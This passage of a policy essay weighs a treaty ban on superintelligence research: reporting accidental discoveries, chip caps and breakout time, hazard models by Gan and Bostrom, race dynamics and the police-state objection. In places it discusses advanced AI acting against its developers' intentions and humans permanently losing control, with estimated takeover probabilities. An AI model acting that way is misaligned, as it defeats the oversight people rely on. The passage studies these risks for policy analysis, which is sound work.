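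To stop at the best moment, however, a government would have to recognise it. Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it came, and they at least knew exactly what they were waiting for. Stopping too late seems worse than stopping too early, because a government can relax a ban but cannot recall a model that has spread.

Part of the opportunity may already be gone, because AI appears to be speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. A ban that began now would probably have to restrict how companies use their best existing models as well as what they train next.

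### Reporting discoveries and keeping them secure

Some people will discover part of the breakthrough by accident. Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty would require each state to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. The commentary suggests borrowing from the US Department of Energy's procedures for handling sensitive nuclear information and from the rules American agencies follow when classified material is released by mistake. Another American precedent is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or use their inventions. Officials have issued hundreds of orders under the act for patents related to cryptography.

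A reporting system gives honest researchers a legal way to disclose a dangerous result. Without one, they can only break the law or stay silent, and if they stay silent, the result remains on an ordinary computer, where someone could steal it. Reports would also give officials some of the evidence that a publication ban hides about how close a breakthrough is. If three unconnected people reported the same method within a year, officials would know that more discoveries were likely.

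The system would be dangerous because it would collect the most valuable results in one place. Under the draft, states would share their reports with the treaty's Research Controls division, where every member state would have a representative. An American laboratory that reported a nearly finished breakthrough might therefore be passing it to China, and vice versa. The fear of theft that reportedly lay behind the NSA's request would apply even more strongly. One solution would be for the shared report to describe what the discovery makes possible, such as a tenfold saving in computing power, while the country where it was made kept the method under guard. But other countries would then have to trust that country not to use it.

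People must also be willing to report the discovery. Someone who made it through forbidden experiments would have a strong reason to hide it unless the law offered an amnesty. The draft promises protection, and asylum if necessary, to people who report others' violations, but it does not clearly promise the same to people who report their own. An amnesty might encourage some people to do the research and confess afterwards. But when a discovery is one step away, a government probably gains more from learning about it than from punishing the person who made it.

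### Paying former researchers

A ban would put many skilled people out of work, including those who knew most about the missing step. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. It grew out of an American effort, begun in 1991, to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union. The Center employed nuclear scientists and kept them in contact with scientists abroad. Scher and colleagues also mention Project Overcast, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War.

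The main benefit of funding other work for AI researchers is that people with good legal jobs have less reason to join a secret project, and their employers know where they are. Paying all 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion annually, which is not much by the industry's standards.

Money would not influence everyone. Soviet scientists needed work because their state had collapsed, but some leading AI researchers are already rich, and a few people see creating superintelligence as a duty. Scher and colleagues present the programme for Soviet scientists as a precedent but give no measure of how well it worked.

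If a government employed former AI researchers together in a closely related field, they would keep their skills and contacts. The government could then quickly return them to AI research if it decided to break the ban, which would give its rivals good reason to worry. Spreading the researchers across medicine, climate science and other fields would reduce this danger, but it would also leave fewer of them working on AI safety.

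### Limiting chips to lengthen breakout time

If a state already has a working method when it decides to break the ban, it may spend most of its breakout time training the model.

If the method needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 10,000 H100s would take about three years to finish the run, and 100,000 would take just under four months, on the assumptions behind the treaty's chip limit. The data centre in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could do it in about eight days if all its chips could work together efficiently. A state that expelled the inspectors from a data centre that size would leave other countries about a week to respond.

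Governments could lengthen that time by capping the production of new chips. This is practical because the supply chain depends on a few companies. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a strict cap would shrink the existing stock without anyone having to destroy it. But a cap would do little to stop the use of a method that works on 16 chips, or of a finished model that someone has already copied.

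The draft treaty would also allow devices that let the coalition disable chips remotely, and would require owners to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not adequately check. Scher and colleagues warn that current technology probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, so for now inspectors would need to be on site.

Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen breakout time the most, but Scher and colleagues decided against it. They think inspectors can track chips and check how people use them, so the longer breakout time is not clearly worth shutting off all AI chips. Keeping the chips also gives countries a reason to join, since members could buy and use them under supervision while outsiders could not buy them. Destroying them would also give any state that hid some chips a larger advantage, because everyone else's would be gone.

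Monitoring large data centres instead of dismantling them is easier to defend if nobody has yet found the missing method. A state that broke the ban would then have to do the research as well as the training, which would give other countries longer to notice and respond. If a state may already have a method that works, monitoring a huge data centre gives very little warning, and the case for dismantling the largest ones is much stronger.

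## What the delay is worth, and who gets there first

Someone can accept that a ban would only delay superintelligence and still want the delay. The AI Futures Project takes roughly this position. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project argued in a July 2026 essay that people can't prevent superintelligence but can postpone it to 2040, so that the world is ready when it comes. The project would slow research, make AI companies more open about their work, and spread power across more companies and countries. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the extra years, and on whether a more careless developer builds superintelligence first.

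### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is the danger per month of having a particular model in the world. The longer people use a model, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of each advance, since a developer who trains a stronger model does not yet know how it will behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

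If developers eventually take all the same steps, slowing them down doesn't reduce the risk from the steps themselves (step hazard), but it adds months of the risk that builds up over time (state hazard). A delay is therefore worth having only if it produces some protection.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The danger at any moment is:

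hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e<sup>−S</sup>

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time S rises by 0.69. Gan assumes that what researchers learn from today's model also lowers the hazard from later ones.

The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. They cover the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project thinks that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. It also thinks strict risk limits would cut that chance to about 40 percent, and Gan works out the productivity of safety research from that judgement. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys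 of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

Under Gan's safest policy, the company stops improving its models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for safety research. Every advance comes a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as the project's judgements imply. If it is as productive as they imply, the chance falls to 2 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services and get nothing for the first 30 months.

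If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. In the same scenario, a company that cuts its research enough to use up a year's delay raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because it spends longer with each dangerous model.

A complete pause can help even if nobody learns anything from it, provided it comes early and chips keep accumulating. This is because the company waits while its model is fairly safe, then uses the extra chips to move faster through the dangerous stages. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but one that begins after about month 13 raises it. This result assumes that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the extra chips could cancel the benefit.

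In Gan's scenario, the first model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. If a ban froze AI at that level for ten years and nobody learned anything about safety, the chance of catastrophe would be about 25 percent. If safety research continued at its usual pace, the chance would stay below 3 percent however long the freeze lasted. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the scenario's 18 months, but they suggest that a ban that also stops safety research might be a poor one. A ban that begins before anyone has built such a model would avoid most of this state hazard.

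### The case for hurrying

The world also faces dangers unrelated to superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can make long-term survival more likely. In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If people stop at a level with a 1 percent yearly risk, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 63 percent, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If safer technology lies ahead, reaching it sooner means less time in danger. But the gain may be small. In one worked example, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

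The argument is much weaker for step hazard. If doubling the speed of research doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, the total danger stays the same. If the danger per year rises faster than speed, slowing down reduces the total. Stopping completely is safest when all the danger comes from new advances, because nobody takes the later steps.

In the simplest model, all technology also speeds up or slows down together. A ban on AI research would leave most research on vaccines and other protective technology legal, although scientists would lose whatever help better AI could have given them. In a newer version of the model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against general stagnation, but it applies less to a ban on one dangerous line of research.

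Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues more directly against a long delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize, also object that delay postpones cures and wealth.

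Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching would therefore raise average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

That figure is easy to misuse. Bostrom notes that it can also be read as the share of people who die, so the same calculation would justify a launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity if it gave the survivors 1,400 years each. His later models include people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, which favours somewhat longer waits.

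Almost nobody who wants a ban wants superintelligence never to exist, so the more useful question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. The best delay is:

t = ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates, it gives these delays:

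| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work makes slow but real progress. If safety work progresses very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it progresses very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths during the wait.

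The table probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, but the 170,000 daily deaths he cites are only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. With that lower rate, the best delay at a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure is a little lower, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages.

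At the lower rate, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This assumes that a safe superintelligence would stop almost all deaths immediately, which favors hurrying.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation. Someone who counts them would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as a case for rushing to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

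### Before or after the breakthrough

Bostrom would move quickly until developers can build the system, then put most of the delay between that point and wide deployment. Safety researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects safety research to progress very fast for a few weeks or months, then fairly fast for perhaps a year before the easy problems run out.

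A ban that stops everyone one step short of the discovery would deny researchers this opportunity. If Bostrom is right, the last month of capability research might do more for safety than years of work on older models. But his plan requires the developer to keep control of a finished and possibly lethal system and hold it back while competitors catch up.

Gan compares start dates for a year-long pause and usually finds that the earliest is best. Starting later is clearly better only if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and much of what researchers learned from earlier models becomes useless. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the earlier knowledge is lost, the best start moves to month 9 of the 18. The remaining risk is then 27 percent instead of 30, a small benefit even under assumptions that favour waiting.

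### When would a ban end?

Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until researchers solve the critical problems of alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They think this could take decades. The treaty's Executive Council would start with the United States and China and could expand. The treaty would also allow the compute limits to be adjusted as circumstances changed.

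It would be hard to tell when those problems are solved. Experts disagree greatly about today's risk, and a ban would prevent the most direct test, building the system. Bostrom also worries that a ban could continue indefinitely without anyone choosing to make it permanent. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety work, and by the end of them, a new group with the same preference would have taken over.

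Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect ordinary safety research to be enough. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they argue that scientists rely too heavily on trial and error for a problem they must solve on the first attempt. They also fear that studying existing models would teach researchers enough to build much more efficient AI but not enough to make it safe. This is a serious problem for any ban that relies on safety research, because that research could bring the forbidden discovery closer.

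Their own plan is to wait for much more intelligent researchers produced through biotechnology, and the obvious objection is that this would take too long. If the method involves changing embryos, the first of these researchers would need about 25 years to grow up and train. In that time, committed AI researchers working at 5 percent of the old pace would do what used to take 15 months. A discovery that was one year away would arrive after 20 years, five years before the new researchers were ready. Methods that worked on adults would be quicker, if anyone could develop them.

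More intelligent people might also be better at building forbidden AI, and they would not necessarily be more cautious. The plan would also require governments to hold back AI for decades while permitting, and probably encouraging, the kind of genetic changes that He Jiankui went to prison for making.

### Would someone more careless get there first?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

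Suppose the leading American company is one month from the discovery and the Chinese company is six months behind it. The Chinese company would make the discovery about seven months after an American ban began. The ban would delay the discovery by six months, but a foreign company would then decide how carefully to proceed.

A critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a similar objection to a pause by one country. Bostrom adds that a national ban with an exemption for security work could push AI into the military, where it would be more secret and more focused on destructive uses. Even a worldwide ban has this problem, because only people willing to break it would continue the research.

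Even if a ban means that someone more careless makes the discovery, it can still reduce the total risk, because the discovery may also become less likely. Suppose that, without a ban, there is a 90 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence within a decade and a 40 percent chance that it then ends in catastrophe. The total risk is 36 percent. If a worldwide ban cuts the chance of superintelligence to 30 percent but raises the chance that it then ends in catastrophe to 70 percent, the total risk falls to 21 percent. If a ban in one country raises the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe to 70 percent but leaves the chance of building it at 90 percent, the total risk rises to 63 percent.

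Supporters of a treaty reply that not every country has to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could deter and detect projects elsewhere if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That argument is persuasive if the discovery needs large computers, but much less so otherwise.

Yudkowsky and Soares think countries would not race if their leaders understood the danger. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they compare superintelligence to nuclear war, which even North Korea has avoided. They accept that some leaders might not be convinced, and say the coalition might then have to use military force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

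The nuclear comparison also shows how hard a ban would be to enforce. North Korea built its bomb despite international law, and the world survived because North Korea has not used it. If building a superintelligence is itself the catastrophe, a single violation would defeat the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply also depends on leaders agreeing that the danger is close to certain. They concede that a reckless state might try to build one if it believed the chance of killing everyone was only 5 percent.

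*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that a country's self-interest can favour a joint pause even when racing would not make catastrophe nearly certain. In the paper's model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is assumed to be 15 percent if the winner has raced, and zero if it has paused to make its AI safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and each country loses C in a catastrophe.

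In a simplified version of their model, the two countries are level, the loser gets nothing, and a country that races against a paused rival always wins the race. Each country values a safe victory at 1 and considers a catastrophe C times as bad as victory is good. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5 on average. A country that breaks the pause has a 15% chance of catastrophe, so it gets 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Breaking the pause is therefore worse than keeping it when C is above about 2.3.

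A country that is far behind is more tempted to cheat. If it is sure to lose under a joint pause but could win by racing, it does better by cheating as long as C is below about 5.7. The leader gives up little by pausing if it expects to win anyway. Roussel and colleagues find a range of cases in which the leader pauses and the country behind it races. They also find cases in which both would prefer a joint pause but each would race if it expected the other to. In those cases, the countries need trust or inspectors to maintain a pause.

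The model doesn't show that governments would agree to a pause today. Roussel and colleagues think the room for one is limited now but growing as more people take the danger seriously. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. A pause in their model still allows a country to win safely later, so it is closer to a temporary halt than to an indefinite ban. The modeled pause also removes all the danger, which no real pause can be guaranteed to do.

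### The police-state objection

The AI researcher Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett of Mechanize have argued that an indefinite ban would end in a global police state. As chips and algorithms improved, the equipment needed for dangerous AI would shrink from a data centre to a few machines and finally to a home computer. Governments would then have to watch everyone in every country, because a single country that didn't take part could defeat the ban.

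Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, writing on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that keeping humanity at its present level forever would probably require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. But in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, they say a ban would not need to be especially invasive now, because frontier AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips. They think meaningful AI development on a laptop might become possible in ten years, but only if governments let chips and algorithms keep improving. Their proposal would also bar governments from building superintelligence.

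How soon the objection applies therefore depends on how well the ban slows research. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, one chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. If the ban holds the yearly fall to 1.32-fold, reaching that point takes ten years. A strict early ban on research might spare people much stricter surveillance later, but it can't do so forever. Anyone who supports a ban for this reason needs a plan to end it before enforcement reaches ordinary homes.

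### Which bans are worth having

A ban is worth having if it reduces risk by enough to justify the wait, even after adding the risk that someone more careless makes the discovery. The next table combines the delays calculated earlier with the test of 0.75 percentage points a year. It counts only people alive today and assumes that the ban lasts until someone makes the discovery, though a government could lift the ban earlier if the safety problem were solved.

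| Remaining work and pace | Delay | Fall in catastrophe risk needed | What people could do with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, at 25% | 3 months | About 0.2 points | Secure existing models and open negotiations |
| 1 month, at 5% | 19 months | About 1.2 points | Run a safety programme like the one in Gan's scenario |
| 1 year, at 25% | 3 years | About 2.3 points | Do several years of safety research |
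| 1 year, at 5% | 19 years | About 14 points | Try several approaches to safety, but probably not raise a generation of enhanced researchers |
| 5 years, at 5% | 95 years | More than almost any estimate of the risk would allow | Raise and train several generations of researchers |

A short delay does little harm, so even a ban that begins one month before the discovery can be worthwhile if a safety programme is ready to start. Without a plan for the months of delay, the ban gains almost nothing and may give a rival the lead. If the discovery is far off, there is time for slower and more ambitious work, but a ban lasting most of a century is hard to justify by the interests of people alive today. The case for such a ban depends mainly on the interests of future generations, and the ban needs a realistic way to end.

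A ban in one country is a poor choice when a careless rival is close behind, however much work remains before the discovery. The leading country could instead pause for part of its lead, use that time for safety research, and resume before the rival catches up. A longer ban makes sense only if the rival stops too.
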